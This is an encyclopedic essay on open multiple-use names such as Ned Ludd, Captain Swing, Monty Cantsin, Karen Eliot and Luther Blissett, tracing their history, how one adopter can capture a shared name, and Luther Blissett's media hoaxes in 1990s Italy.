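# Open multiple-use names: Luther Blissett, Monty Cantsin, Anonymous and personas that anyone may adopt

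## What is an open multiple-use name?

An open multiple-use name, or open name for short, is a name that anyone may adopt, without permission, to speak or act. English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century signed their threatening letters Ned Ludd. North American artists began to share the name Monty Cantsin in the late 1970s, activists in Bologna launched Luther Blissett in 1994, and pranksters, hackers and protesters have acted as Anonymous since about 2005.

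Early on 17 June 1995, a listener rang *Radio Blissett*, a late-night show on a left-wing station in Rome, and suggested taking over a night bus. The presenter chose the number 30 and told the audience where to gather. At 2:55 the group got on with drums, confetti, drinks and portable stereos tuned to the show, and bought a single ticket on the grounds that they were all Luther Blissett. Police stopped the bus twenty minutes later. The group occupied another bus, and police stopped that too. In the fight that followed, officers used truncheons, one of them got hurt and one fired three shots into the air. The station broadcast the noise from a mobile phone. About ten of the group ended up at the police station, facing charges that included seditious assembly.

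*Mondo Mitomane 1994-96*, an essay by someone using the name Blissett, is the source of this story. The writer plainly enjoys a tall tale, so the details may be exaggerated, but the logic is clear enough. The group used one name to cover everyone's fare, but the name no longer covered them all once the police had people to arrest.

### What changes when anyone can sign

An ordinary pseudonym hides a writer's legal name but still lets the writer build a reputation. The legal scholar Heymann, in *The Birth of the Authornym*, treats the choice of name as a way for authors to sort their work, such as by publishing scholarship under one name and mystery novels under another. A reader who liked the last mystery then knows which name to look for, without knowing who the author is. This works because the same person uses the name each time. That person suffers if the books get worse, and can object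 if a stranger starts using the name.

If strangers may also sign with the name and nobody can stop them, readers can no longer infer much about the next book from a good one, since somebody else may have written it. One adopter's promise doesn't bind the others. An adopter who does something stupid harms everyone else who uses the name, but still has a legal name to fall back on. The name still acquires a reputation, though nobody owns it. The media scholar Deseriis (2015), in *On agonistic democracy and Anonymous*, points out that each use of the name Anonymous affects how the public sees it, and therefore affects later uses.

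In *All or None?* (1997), the activists of the autonome a.f.r.i.k.a. gruppe defined a multiple name as "a name that anyone can use", whose inventors claim neither a monopoly on it nor copyright. They wrote that once people link the name to a recognisable way of acting, a persona forms around it, an imaginary person with a history and a character, and newcomers who act in that way become part of that person. The name "Anonymous" began as a label without a persona and acquired one later. The anthropologist Coleman recounts that the image board 4chan enforced the name for all its users, so at first it meant only that a post was unsigned.

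### Controlled names and open ones

Much of the vocabulary for open multiple-use names comes from Deseriis, who took part in Luther Blissett in the 1990s. Deseriis (2012), in *Improper Names*, defined the improper name as "the adoption of the same pseudonym by organized collectives, affinity groups and individual authors". An affinity group is a small circle of activists who trust one another. "Improper" is a pun on "proper name", which picks out one bearer and is, in a sense, that bearer's property. Raunig (2017), in *Name and Impropriety*, a review of Deseriis's later book, writes that an improper name has no clearly defined bearer and that no individual can own it.

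The term covers two arrangements. A *collective pseudonym* is a shared name whose use a defined group controls, such as Nicolas Bourbaki, the invented author under whose name a circle of mathematicians published. A *multiple-use name*, such as Luther Blissett, is one whose uses are decentralised. Deseriis, quoted by Raunig, writes that such names come with "virtually no guidelines or instructions for use". *What Matter Who's Speaking?*, a chapter of Nicholas Thoburn's book *Anti-Book*, contrasts Bourbaki's closed circle with Luther Blissett, a name open to anyone.

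Usage varies. *Is Anonymous a New Form of Luddism?* (Deseriis, 2013) uses "collective pseudonym" and "multiple-use name" interchangeably and applies both to Ned Ludd and Anonymous. The distinction is still worth keeping because it concerns control over the name, which words like "shared" and "collective" obscure.

People who adopt an open name can still face some pressure. Thoburn concedes that people without a certain cultural competence would have found it hard to pass as Luther Blissett, and that there were efforts to keep racist, sexist and fascist material from appearing under the name. But no one needed permission to use the name, so there was none to withdraw from an adopter who ignored those efforts.

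### Three questions that sort the cases

One can judge how open a name is by asking who may adopt it, who can expel an adopter, and who can prove that a statement is authentic. The answers show whether the name has a gatekeeper, a person or group that can enforce decisions about who may use it. The table applies these questions to two open names and to two shared names that can be mistaken for open ones, Wu Ming and Alan Smithee. Wu Ming is a collective of Italian novelists, most of whose founders had used the name Luther Blissett. Alan Smithee is a screen credit that the Directors Guild of America introduced in 1969 so that directors could disown films that a production company had recut.

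| Name | Who may adopt it? | Who can expel an adopter? | Who can prove a statement authentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther Blissett | Anyone | No one | No one; all adopters have equal authority |
| Anonymous | Anyone | No one, though chat operators control their own channels | No one, for the name as a whole |
| Wu Ming | Members of a small collective | The collective | The collective, whose members are publicly known |
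| Alan Smithee | A director with the guild's permission, for one film | The guild, by refusing permission | The guild and the studio, which know who asked |

Smithee is the case most easily mistaken for an open name, because unrelated directors shared the credit and audiences could not tell them apart. But a director could not simply take it. The guild's later contract with the studios gives an idea of the procedure, though it covers pseudonyms in general and does not mention Smithee. Under the DGA's *Directors' Credits* (2020), a director has five business days to ask for a pseudonym after first viewing the version the studio intends to release. A council of the guild decides, using "stringent criteria". If the studio objects, a panel with equal numbers from each side votes, and it can make the director give up residuals, the payments for later showings, in return for the change. The director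 must also refrain from criticising the film in public.

The guild could decide who used the name Smithee, but not what people took it to mean. Deseriis (2015), in *Improper Names*, follows the name until it became a contested signature and no longer worked as a signal to Hollywood insiders.

Wu Ming controls its name in a more ordinary way. In *Declaration of intents*, Wu Ming (2000) announced that a company of five named writers would administer "the Wu Ming trademark". The group later explained that the corporate language was a joke, but the control was real. Members number themselves by the alphabetical order of their surnames, and the group's own page, *Wu Ming*, gives their legal names and lists the three who have remained since 2015 as Wu Ming 1, 2 and 4. A reader cannot become Wu Ming 3. The collective controls only its own signature, not the Chinese phrase, which can mean "anonymous"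 and, according to MIT's profile of one member, *Wu Ming 1*, is a common byline among Chinese citizens who demand democracy.

No one is in charge of the name Luther Blissett. For *What ever happened to Luther Blissett?*, the journalist Baker (2016) looked into a brawl at a Rome bookshop that turned out to be staged, and exchanged emails with a person who took credit for it. This person would answer only as Luther Blissett. Baker promised to describe the correspondent as just one of the world's Luther Blissetts and "not the authority". The correspondent replied that everyone who uses the name has the authority to act as Luther Blissett. The founders have no better claim to the name. Their organised network, the Luther Blissett Project, ended itself in a mock ritual suicide in 1999, but a Greek musician has been making songs under the name with collaborators since 2009.

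The name Anonymous is equally open, but its adopters have relied on meeting places that are not. Deseriis notes that no institution can prevent anyone from using the name and that no formal procedure exists for expelling anyone. However, participants planned mainly in online chat channels, some of them invite-only, where operators had power and participants argued over what others had done. Someone whom the operators remove from a channel can still act as Anonymous but loses their collaborators, which may matter more than keeping the name.

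### Why people adopt an open name

People have long used shared names because they feared reprisal. A letter signed "Ned Ludd" did not identify anyone a manufacturer could prosecute. Deseriis, as quoted by Raunig, says one function of improper names is to "make it difficult for authorities to track down specific individuals". An open name hides who signed a text, but it does not protect people from informers or from the traces they leave on computers. Coleman (2019) recalls that the core participants in Anonymous ended up betrayed and arrested.

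An adopter with no audience also gets one immediately. Two members of Wu Ming described this to the media scholar Jenkins (2006), in *How Slapshot Inspired a Cultural Revolution (Part One)*, as "open reputation": whatever anyone did as Luther Blissett added to the hero's legend, and the next person to use the name became that hero. According to Deseriis, this is how people without a voice of their own acquire "symbolic power" outside any institution. A letter from Ned Ludd, for example, carried weight because other people had already broken machines, not because its writer held an office, as a magistrate does.

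An open name can also make a group look large, because someone who receives ten letters signed with it can't tell whether they came from ten people or one. Wu Ming 1 told Jenkins that hundreds were using Luther Blissett's name within a few months. That may well be right, but it is a founder's estimate, and an open name has no membership list to check it against. The impression of numbers need not be false. Luddites in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and the Manchester area had different local fights, and Deseriis argues that a name circulating without control brings such unrelated struggles into a common space. A shared name can also embolden the people who use it. Wu Ming 1 compared this to the scene in *Spartacus* where every captured slave claims to be Spartacus: when a whole community takes responsibility for what one member does, members feel less alone and give more.

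Some adopters object to individual authorship. Wu Ming 2 explained the objection to Jenkins using the example of Raymond Carver, a short-story writer whose editor, Gordon Lish, cut his stories so heavily that the famous endings were really Lish's. If Lish had been a post office clerk who suggested the same cut over a beer, nobody would have known, and critics would go on praising Carver's endings. On this view, every author is already a collective, and using an open name merely acknowledges this. Coleman makes a related argument for anonymity, that it moves attention "from the messenger to the message".

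That last argument is hard to reconcile with pooled reputation. Once Luther Blissett was famous, a prank was news partly because Luther Blissett had done it, which drew attention back to the messenger. An adopter can want both a shared reputation and less attention on the messenger, but probably not from the same act.

### Coherence and accountability

Having no gatekeeper creates two problems. The first is coherence, since a persona may stop being recognisable when nobody vets the people who adopt it. The autonome a.f.r.i.k.a. gruppe thought that the imaginary person dies if the shared practice is no longer distinct. This is a constant risk, because Deseriis finds across five cases that people soon take up such names for different and sometimes opposed purposes. Coleman describes, for example, how people later used the name Anonymous for anti-terrorism campaigns on the side of the nation-state.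 Many earlier members would have vehemently opposed these campaigns, but they had no means of taking the name back.

Accountability is the other problem. In November 2015, people acting as Anonymous published an inaccurate list of politicians with alleged ties to the Ku Klux Klan, and others targeted supposedly pro-ISIS Twitter accounts, many of which had nothing to do with the Islamic State. Deseriis reports the standard complaint that Anonymous exposes others while refusing exposure. A politician wrongly included on the list would want to know who compiled it. They might also ask whether anyone else who uses the name owes them a correction, which is a separate question because an adopter in another country may have learned of the list from the news.

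Luther Blissett is also a retired footballer, a former striker for Watford and AC Milan. The activists took his name without ever giving him a reason he understood, and if he had wanted them to stop, it is hard to see whom he could have asked. He told an Italian journalist, whom Baker quotes, that he found the idea ridiculous at first but on reflection was happy about it.

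## Where did open names come from, and why did some become one person's property?

The names Ned Ludd and Captain Swing came out of disputes over pay and machinery, in which anyone who signed a threat with their legal name risked hanging. No one ever made either name their own. Monty Cantsin began in an art scene about a century and a half later, as an offer to share a pop star's fame, but within a few years many people took the name to mean one performer, Istvan Kantor. This is an example of *capture*, in which one person or group becomes identified with a name meant for everyone.

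### Ned Ludd

There may once have been a real Ned Ludd. Navickas (2005), in *The search for 'General Ludd'*, traces the name to a Leicestershire expression for a machine-breaker, which allegedly came from a man who destroyed stocking frames, or knitting machines, in Leicester in 1779. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, places the name's first use in the disturbances in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold on 11 March 1811. Local knitters objected to wide frames, on which employers made cheap material for cut-and-sewn stockings, and to the hiring of workers who had not served the legally required apprenticeship. For a month they had been breaking into shops and removing the jack wires, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. At Arnold they smashed the frames. Attacks followed almost nightly in the surrounding villages, and for weeks the authorities arrested nobody.

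By early 1812 the name had reached Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire, where people in other trades hated different machines. Around Manchester the main complaint was the steam loom, and attacks often grew out of food riots. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were the croppers, who trimmed the nap off woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds and stood to lose their work to the shearing frame.

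Navickas thinks the name travelled by word of mouth at first and through newspaper reports over longer distances, so a cropper who heard the news from Nottingham could sign as Ludd without meeting a Nottingham knitter. Groups in Nottingham and Huddersfield may also have corresponded. In May 1812 a spy working for Joseph Radcliffe, a Huddersfield magistrate, seized a letter from "Peter Plush", secretary to General Ludd senior at Nottingham, to General Ludd junior at Huddersfield, but the writer may have been joking about having an organisation.

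*Writings of the Luddites*, edited by Binfield, collects roughly 200 of the surviving texts, including letters, songs, petitions and proclamations. That total can't be used as a count of Ludd letters, because some writers used other names (one threat to a Manchester firm came from a "Mr Twist") and nobody knows how many letters the recipients threw away.

People took letters in Ludd's name seriously because machines were being broken, and some writers made their threats look like legal documents. In March 1812 a self-styled solicitor to General Ludd sent Radcliffe a mock summons from "Ludd Court at Nottingham". It ordered him to stop acting as a magistrate, or the general and his "well organized army" would enforce the summons against his person and property. Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* attributes most of the fear that the Luddites caused to this phantom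 leader. That may overstate his importance, since manufacturers also feared the frame-smashing and mill-burning themselves, but the name did let a letter-writer in a quiet district exploit the fear caused by violence elsewhere.

### The hunt for a general

Magistrates wanted to find the man in charge. According to Navickas, many of their spies looked for Ludd rather than for other participants, and some reported finding him. Abraham Kaye, a private in the Bolton militia, reported seeing "one called General Ludd" with a pike in his hand and a face that was very white, "but not the natural colour". Other spies identified John Hurst as the general. At a trial over illegal oaths, a prosecution witness repeated talk among workmen that Ludd was reviewing about 300 men two or three times a week.

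Captain Frederick Raynes, an officer stationed east of Manchester to suppress the Luddites, saw no reason to believe they had a single leader. In each district, he wrote, "the most daring and aspiring assumed the title of General Ludd", which is a fair description of an open name. General Maitland, whom the government sent north to restore order, also thought that magistrates were exaggerating. He was sure a conspiracy existed but doubted that it was as large or coordinated as many people believed.

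The hunt for Ludd made him seem more real. Thomas Whittaker, a Stockport silk weaver who may have been a spy, reported that seven counties would supply 500,000 men capable of bearing arms. Luddites had reason to believe such figures because the numbers gave them courage, and magistrates had reason to believe them because they wanted troops. Navickas argues that the two sides built the myth together.

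Binfield notes that dozens of accused Luddites were acquitted in Lancashire in 1812. In January 1813 the state executed George Mellor and other Luddites in Yorkshire. Mellor had taken part in the murder of the mill owner William Horsfall. A few more threatening letters to officials followed. The movement faded without the capture of General Ludd, for reasons that included some wage concessions, cheaper food and the return of foreign trade.

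### Private grudges

Anyone could sign an open name, including someone who simply disliked a neighbour. Historians have trouble showing how often people used these names for private grudges because so few culprits were caught. In *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, Navickas describes arson as a crime that crossed easily between personal vengeance and collective protest, and follows one such case around Wakefield.

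In spring 1812 a farmer there named Matthew Tomlinson noted in his diary a rumour that the machine-breakers would go after threshing machines next. Many of his neighbours took theirs down. Tomlinson thought this foolish, because labourers who had never planned to break anything would be emboldened by their employers' fear. He kept his own machine running but guarded his grain stacks with a gun until nearly one in the morning. On 10 May, someone set fire to a threshing machine in a barn at Soothill, about six miles away. The postmaster at Leeds, reporting what may have been the same fire, wrote that no threatening letters had arrived but blamed the croppers anyway.

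The authorities never found out whether the arsonist was a Luddite, an out-of-work labourer or a personal enemy of the farmer. By then, officials were ready to attribute a fire to Ludd even if the arsonist hadn't used the name.

### Captain Swing

Farm labourers in the south of England used the same method in 1830, when threshing machines were taking away their main winter work, beating grain from the stalks by hand. *Captain Swing*, an online encyclopedia article, reproduces an earlier threat over these machines, from 1811, in which the writer warned a Berkshire farmer that "the Labourine People" would burn his ricks and barns and shoot him. Such threats had no common signature until 1830.

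Rioters destroyed a threshing machine in the Elham Valley in Kent on 28 August 1830, and about three weeks later the word "Swing" appeared on walls between Canterbury and Dover. Two local farmers received letters signed with the same word. One was told to put away his machine by Monday or "you shall have a 'SWING'", so at this stage the word was both the sender's name and the threatened punishment. It probably referred to the swinging stick of a flail, the tool the machines replaced.

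According to Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing*, the Swing movement spread to twenty-two counties in three months, and a threatening letter usually came before an attack. A letter was easy to send and might get a machine dismantled before anyone broke it. The name had effects even where there was little violence. Richards, in *"Captain Swing" in the West Midlands*, finds few fires in Staffordshire and Shropshire, but argues that the threat of Swing brought hidden divisions in rural society into the open.

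The government looked for the people behind the outbreak, as it had in 1812, but it never found a Captain Swing. Past Tense's *Yesterday in radical history* (2018) says that Robert Peel, the home secretary, sent a lawyer named Maule to Kent in October 1830, after a proposal for a central investigator with police officers at his disposal. Maule later supervised prosecutions in several counties. The History Jar's *Captain Swing* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people were tried, of whom nineteen were hanged and at least 481 transported to Australia.

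People with other grievances also used the name Swing. After arson and rioting in Carlisle, hundreds of miles from Kent, local gentlemen received letters signed with several pseudonyms, including Swing. The two men tried for arson were handloom weavers, not farm labourers. The History Jar suggests that disturbances in Yorkshire probably came from separate grievances too, and that people there took advantage of the unrest in the south. Navickas credits the invented captain with giving the riots coherence across regions, but warns historians against assuming that they had the same causes everywhere.

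### The open pop star

Shared names appeared in the counterculture and the art world before Monty Cantsin. Home's *Neoism, Plagiarism and Praxis* mentions that several of the San Francisco Diggers, a 1960s radical group, used the name Emmett Grogan. *Multiple names*, a short history of the practice, starts with Klaos Oldanburg, a name two British mail artists promoted in the mid-1970s. Mail artists send one another work by post instead of showing it in galleries, which makes it easy to pass a name around.

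David Zack, an American critic and mail artist, was making giant photocopied folios in Portland, Oregon, with the Latvian musician Maris Kundzins (some sources write Kundzin). One night Kundzins started singing into a tape recorder, in Latvian, about toilets and traffic. Forschung Künstlerpublikationen's *Monty Cantsin* quotes Zack's account, in which the two decided to make Kundzins an "open pop star", whose personality anyone could assume. They mouthed his name until it came out as Monty Cantsins, then played with "can't sin" and "can't sing" to suggest that this star "could be a thief as well as a saint".

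Sources disagree about the year. Forschung Künstlerpublikationen gives 1978, while Home's *Neoist Manifestos* (1991) gives 1977. Zack's story gives no date, and either year fits what came next.

Zack meant Cantsin to be the most talented star in history, better than Elvis Presley and Frank Sinatra combined, and anyone who performed under the name could share in the star's fame and add to it. Home writes that Kundzins took on the identity first and that he and Zack then posted cards asking other artists to adopt it. There is no sign that they considered what to do if one adopter became much better known than the rest.

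### How the name became Kantor's

Zack had met Istvan Kantor, a Hungarian musician, in Budapest in 1976. The most detailed account of what followed is an article by the English writer and artist Stewart Home, from his magazine *Smile*, reprinted on the web archive The Seven by Nine Squares. Zack persuaded Kantor to leave for the West. Kantor went to Paris on a student visa, then settled in Montreal in September 1977. In 1978 he visited Portland, where Zack and the mail artist Al Ackerman gave him ideas for playing Monty Cantsin. He was supposed to be one of several people using the name.

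Early in 1979 Kantor returned to Montreal and gathered a group of young artists around him. The Portland circle had talked of "No Ism", an open grouping of artists who opposed the gallery system. According to *Neoism as Negation & the Negation of Neoism*, on Stewart Home's website, the Montreal group turned this into *Neoism*, a loose movement that mixed performance, pranks and manifestos. The open pop star Cantsin became its members' shared name, and Kantor was the obvious central figure in Montreal.

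One of Kantor's early actions under the name in Montreal let any passer-by become Monty Cantsin by sitting in a chair. On 22 May 1979, he and a colleague, Lion Lazer, put the chair on a street corner with a "Neoism" sign and handed out flyers. According to *A Neoist Research Project*, an anthology published under the open name, people could sit down and have their picture taken for later exhibition as portraits of Cantsin.

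Stewart Home describes the later performances much less favourably. In *Neoism*, a chapter on his website, he writes that Kantor would offer "his" chair to the audience during often violent shows, but so aggressively that he scared off people who might have accepted. In another series, a nurse drew Kantor's blood and he used it in the performance. Home says the group designed such actions to get scandalised press coverage. If so, they were bound to work against an open name, because a reader who saw Kantor's picture above the name Monty Cantsin would naturally conclude that he was Cantsin.

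In a 1986 text on The Seven by Nine Squares, Home recalled that by April 1984, when he met the Neoists in London, Kantor was no longer encouraging everyone to be Monty Cantsin. Home learned of the idea from Pete Horobin, a Neoist based in Scotland, and took it up enthusiastically, as did other Europeans. Within a year Home had lost count of the people using the name, and he says Kantor then sent round letters claiming to be the "real" Monty Cantsin. The timing makes sense, since Kantor had no need to claim the name while few others used it.

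Home left the movement in 1985, partly over these letters and partly over some Neoists' use of fascist imagery. He had decided to leave that spring, but kept a promise to attend a festival in June in the Italian village of Ponte Nossa. Participants there covered the walls with hundreds of different portraits, all labelled Monty Cantsin. Home walked out after a row at four in the morning, more certain that he was right to leave the movement.

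Other people went on using the name without Kantor's permission. The organisers of a Berlin festival in December 1986 listed the addresses of 99 Monty Cantsins who took part in person or by post. But outsiders still mostly associated the name with Kantor. In 2008 a Canadian gallery held a retrospective of Zack's work, with Kantor as curator. The New Gallery's notice, *David Zack* (2008), credits Zack with the open pop star project but introduces Kantor as "also known as Monty Cantsin, the founder of Neoism". González was still interviewing him as Monty Cantsin Amen in 2020, in *MESSENGER NRP (Neoist Research Project) 02*.

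### Kantor's side

Kantor has never renounced the original offer. In an interview with Hoolboom (2013), *Blood, Noise and the Spectre of Neoism*, he says, "I am not the only Monty Cantsin in the laboratory of life." He says that anyone can be Cantsin, whatever their religion, gender, race or age, and that some people are Cantsin without knowing it. He recalls an early performance in which he passed a hat around for everyone to try on and declared that everybody in the room was Monty Cantsin. In the same interview he gives his current name as "Istvan Kantor Monty Cantsin? AMEN!", which could be a claim to the name or a way of distinguishing himself from the other Cantsins.

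Most of the evidence against Kantor comes from Home, who was a rival. The issue of *Smile* with the hostile history of Neoism also contains an essay in which Home, under another name, says that he spreads ideas he considers false and watches how people react. The story of the "real Cantsin" letters therefore deserves some caution. But we don't have to rely on Home to know that people came to identify the name with Kantor, and that could have happened without any letters. Raunig, reviewing Deseriis's book, blames the Neoist circle more than Kantor and describes the Cantsin experiment as "trapped in the narcissistic networks of Neoism".

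### Karen Eliot

Home launched the name Karen Eliot in July 1985, soon after the break. The quarrels produced two rivals to Cantsin, Karen Eliot and "No Cantsin". Home called Karen Eliot a "collective pseudonym", but no group controlled it. Anyone could use the name without asking, and Home urged everyone to do so and to publish a magazine called *Smile*. The purpose was "to examine practically the philosophical question of individuality".

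After running into the same trouble as Kantor, Home added a second condition, that an adopter whom the public begins to confuse with the name has to largely stop using it. In 1986 he moved from performance to gallery installations and began to get respectable reviews. People in the London art world started to treat Karen Eliot as another name for Stewart Home. He then worked under a variety of names, including his legal one, and more or less stopped using Eliot. He wrote that such tactics "are essential if multiple names are to remain 'open'".

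This was not a great sacrifice, since Home later built a reputation by publishing books as Stewart Home. It worked only in part. *Eliot, Karen*, an entry in VIAF, the international file that libraries use to keep track of authors, classes Eliot as a person. It lists two related names, Stewart Home and Ross Martin, whereas a name fully captured by one person would have only one.

### What favours capture

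The most obvious reason an open name becomes one person's property is that one adopter keeps using it. Kantor used the name Cantsin for more than forty years, while most others tried it for a festival or a few issues of a magazine, so anyone who came across the name was likely to come across him. No one used Ludd's name in this way. Its adopters were scattered over several counties, and the most intense period of attacks lasted only about two years.

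The rewards probably mattered more. If the Bolton spies had convinced a court that John Hurst was General Ludd, Hurst might have hanged for it, whereas Kantor could expect invitations and reviews for being Monty Cantsin. A Luddite who wanted attention as much as any performance artist would have had to enjoy the fame in private or take a very large risk, so fear of punishment did more to prevent one person from claiming Ludd's name than any principle of sharing could have.

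Outside demand for an identifiable person helps tie an open name to one adopter, even when the adopter resists. In 1830 newspapers could blame the riots on Captain Swing without identifying a real person, but a gallery needs someone to invite and pay, and a reviewer wants an artist whose next show can be compared with the last. Historians also tend to focus on individuals. In an essay on his website, Stewart Home complains that a 1991 book by Géza Perneczky gave too much space to Kantor and himself at the expense of an accurate history of Neoism. He suspects that Kantor interested the book's Hungarian readers because Kantor was a Hungarian émigré.

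Some open roles give a would-be star less to take over. Horobin had devised one called the Principle Player, which people took on by performing short scripts or writing new ones. In these scripts, the player might go without food for a day or make a pot of tea for everyone present. Zack, by contrast, had offered the role of the greatest pop star in history, which was likely to attract people who wanted to be stars.

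Finally, Zack let anyone be Monty Cantsin but made no rule against one person becoming *the* Monty Cantsin. A rule might have helped, since other adopters could have pointed to it when Kantor's letters arrived, but without a gatekeeper nobody could have enforced it. Home's rule for Karen Eliot had some effect because it restrained Home himself. A more possessive adopter could have ignored it.

An open name is easier to keep from becoming one person's property if precautions are taken before anyone is famous. The people behind Luther Blissett knew the Cantsin story and hid the origins of their name behind invented legends. In a message on Stewart Home's website, one of them wrote that a failure like Cantsin's was no longer possible, "first of all because there is no Istvan Kantor here".

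## How was Luther Blissett run, and what was done in his name?

Nobody was in charge of the name Luther Blissett. For five years, a network called the Luther Blissett Project, strongest in Bologna and Rome, devised ways of using the name and encouraged others to adopt it. Anyone could sign a leaflet "Luther Blissett" without the Project's permission or help, even if they had never heard of it.

*Mondo Mitomane*, itself signed Luther Blissett, traces the idea to the Transmaniacs, a collective of far-left pranksters in Bologna. They wanted an "uncontrollable golem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its maker. Wu Ming 1, one of the founders, told Jenkins that he and his friends kept rewatching the ice-hockey comedy *Slap Shot* because they liked Paul Newman's scheming hero. They decided to create their own trickster, whom anyone could play.

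### One rule and a newsletter

Wu Ming 2, another founder, later said the only rule was that people who signed a work "Luther Blissett" could not claim exclusive copyright on it. They were benefiting from a reputation that others had built, so they had to let anyone copy the work, provided the copying wasn't for profit. The rule limited what adopters could do with their work afterwards, but not who could adopt the name or what they could write.

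Roberto Bui, also known as Wu Ming 1, writes in a farewell essay, *Muddled Reflections In Articulo Mortis* (Bui, 1999), that the Project had no formal rule against copyright. Refusing it was part of a "style", a set of unwritten rules that people picked up from one another and that also ruled out racist and nationalist uses. Bui says that the Project never had a "watchdog committee", so members who disliked a particular use could only criticise it. For example, *Capital*, a glossy Italian business magazine, signed all its book reviews "Luther Blissett". In *Heise and the truth about LB's seppuku*, Bui (1999) says that the founders despised this but asks what they could do about it.

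The closest thing Luther Blissett had to a central office was an electronic newsletter, *LBP News*, which Bui edited with helpers. People using the name could email the newsletter to announce something signed "Luther Blissett". The Italian edition went out once or twice a week to almost 400 subscribers. They often forwarded it to other lists, which Bui estimates doubled or tripled its circulation. About a hundred people received an English edition, which also went to Nettime, a mailing list on internet culture with about 1,000 subscribers.

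### A face and too many origins

In late 1994 two graphic artists, Andrea Alberti and Edi Bianco, gave Blissett a face. According to the art website inenart, they combined portraits of Wu Ming 1's great-uncles from the 1930s and 1940s. In *How Luther Blissett Reached "Chi l'ha visto?"*, Blissett says instead that unknown people blended male and female faces into an androgynous icon. This second account better suits a hero who could be anybody and may have been invented for that purpose, which is a reason to trust the first.

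Adopters also invented stories about where the name came from. *Digital Identities Patterns in Information Flows* (Stalder, 2000) retells one that credits Ray Johnson, an American pioneer of mail art. In that story, an Italian correspondent sent Johnson a press cutting with a football report on the back. The report said that even Luther Blissett would have scored a certain goal, and Johnson wrote back to ask who Luther Blissett was. In *Luther Blissett's Fama*, the name belongs to a secret brotherhood that announced itself in the United States in the early 1970s. *The origin of Luther Blissett* is a short piece by Kafka about a creature that lurks on the stairs, with the creature's name changed.

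Some of these stories got into the newspapers. According to a background note printed with l'Unità's *Uno, dieci, un milione. Ma chi è Luther Blissett?* (1996), the name resurfaced in 1992 at a "Pan-American" meeting on subversion, attended by Coleman Healy, described as one of America's most radical artists. Blissett points out that Healy is a fictional serial killer from a James Ellroy novel.

The false origin stories made it hard for any adopter to overrule the others by appealing to the founder's intentions, because there were half a dozen supposed founders, most of them imaginary.

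### The radio show

*Radio Blissett* began in Bologna in autumn 1994, months before the Rome version whose listeners took over the night bus. It was an exercise in *psychogeography*, the study of how city streets affect the people who move through them. A presenter sat in the studio with a map and a marker pen while patrols drove or walked around the city and phoned in what they saw. Listeners told the patrols where to go next. Gabriele Romagnoli, a reporter for *La Stampa*, joined in as Luther Blissett one Wednesday night in early 1995. That night a 76-year-old hydraulic engineer spent twenty minutes explaining how to get around underground, and a patrol took aspirin to a girl who had phoned in with a fever.

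Everyone on the air spoke as Luther Blissett and said "I". Wu Ming 2 recalled that when one speaker said something another disliked, the second would come on and announce, "I don't agree with what I said before." Articles by Luther Blissett could contradict each other in the same way. This handled disagreement neatly, because contradictions that would be a problem for a political party's spokespeople were in character for a trickster who kept changing his mind.

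It could not have worked for every disagreement, because a persona with no consistent character stops being recognisable. But Stalder, a media theorist, argues that an authoritative version would also have ended the persona, because newcomers could no longer have adapted it to their own purposes. The Roman group staged a "psychic attack" on the idea of identity at three in the morning on 28 May 1995, when about 70 people blocked the road outside the state registry office, handed out leaflets against proper names and chanted "Om".

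### Harry Kipper

Blissett became nationally known through a hoax about a missing English artist. On the night of 3 January 1995, members of the Project faxed the Udine office of ANSA, Italy's main news agency. By Blissett's account, ANSA's release quoted the fax word for word, and the regional papers quoted the release word for word the next day.

*An Artist Disappears*, one of these reports, described Harry Kipper as a 33-year-old with dark-red hair and "magnetic blue eyes". It said he had spent several summers cycling around Europe so that his route would spell the word "ART" on the map. The A ran from Madrid to London and Toulon. He was partway through the T when he made an unexplained detour to Bosnia and vanished. The report named three people who supposedly knew him, all of them real and all of whom knew about the hoax: the novelist Stewart Home, the artist Piermario Ciani and Federico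 Guglielmi, a "Bolognese artist" who later became Wu Ming 4.

On 6 January the staff of *Chi l'ha visto?* ("Has anybody seen them?"), a missing-persons show on state television, rang a number in Bologna. A crew filmed there and in Udine, then flew to London, where Home and a friend showed them Kipper's former home, a half-demolished building in the East End. The crew thought that Kipper might have staged his disappearance as a performance, a suspicion the hoaxers had planted. It let sceptical journalists doubt the disappearance while still believing that Kipper existed.

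The editors pulled the report just before broadcast, after a freelance correspondent for the show in Udine heard rumours that Kipper did not exist. The hoaxers had already given the story to the national papers, which ran it with headlines about how the show had been fooled.

Blissett presents this as a victory over the "TV cops", whose searches for runaways and draft dodgers the hoaxers regarded as a form of policing, though the show presumably also looked for people who wanted to be found. As a test of the press, the hoax had mixed results. The newspapers relied on the agency, and the agency relied on an unchecked fax with some phone numbers. But one local journalist who listened to gossip was enough to stop the broadcast. The hoaxers' own statement, whose title says that Luther Blissett "almost" reached the show, was more modest than later retellings.

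### The satanists of Viterbo

In the mid-1990s many Italian journalists were writing about satanic cults and child abuse. Police in Bologna had arrested a group of heavy metal fans who called themselves the Children of Satan and accused them of ritual abuse. The courts later acquitted them. Members of the Project thought that the case was baseless and that ordinary counter-arguments weren't working, so they tried feeding the press false stories of the same kind and then revealing the hoaxes.

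The longest of these hoaxes took place in Viterbo, a conservative city north of Rome. NERO's *Communication Guerrillas* dates its start to January 1996, when satanic graffiti appeared on the city's old walls. Anonymous letters followed, alleging links between local right-wing politicians, neo-Nazis and black magic. In May someone found candles, burned photographs and signs of a fight in a wood, the apparent remains of a black mass. A vigilante group, the Committee for the Safeguard of Morals, then began supplying the press with information about the cult. One newspaper reported a brawl between the committee and the satanists, although neither group existed.

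Finally the hoaxers sent newsrooms a video of a black mass in which satanists apparently sacrificed a virgin, who screamed off camera. A national news programme showed it. Luther Blissett then sent RAI, the state broadcaster, a longer cut in which the satanists and the virgin joined hands and danced a tarantella.

The Viterbo hoax is better evidence against the press than the Kipper hoax, because it went on for about a year and no journalist seems to have uncovered it. Each report made the next more believable, since an editor who doubted the committee's letters could find apparent support in the graffiti and in other papers' coverage.

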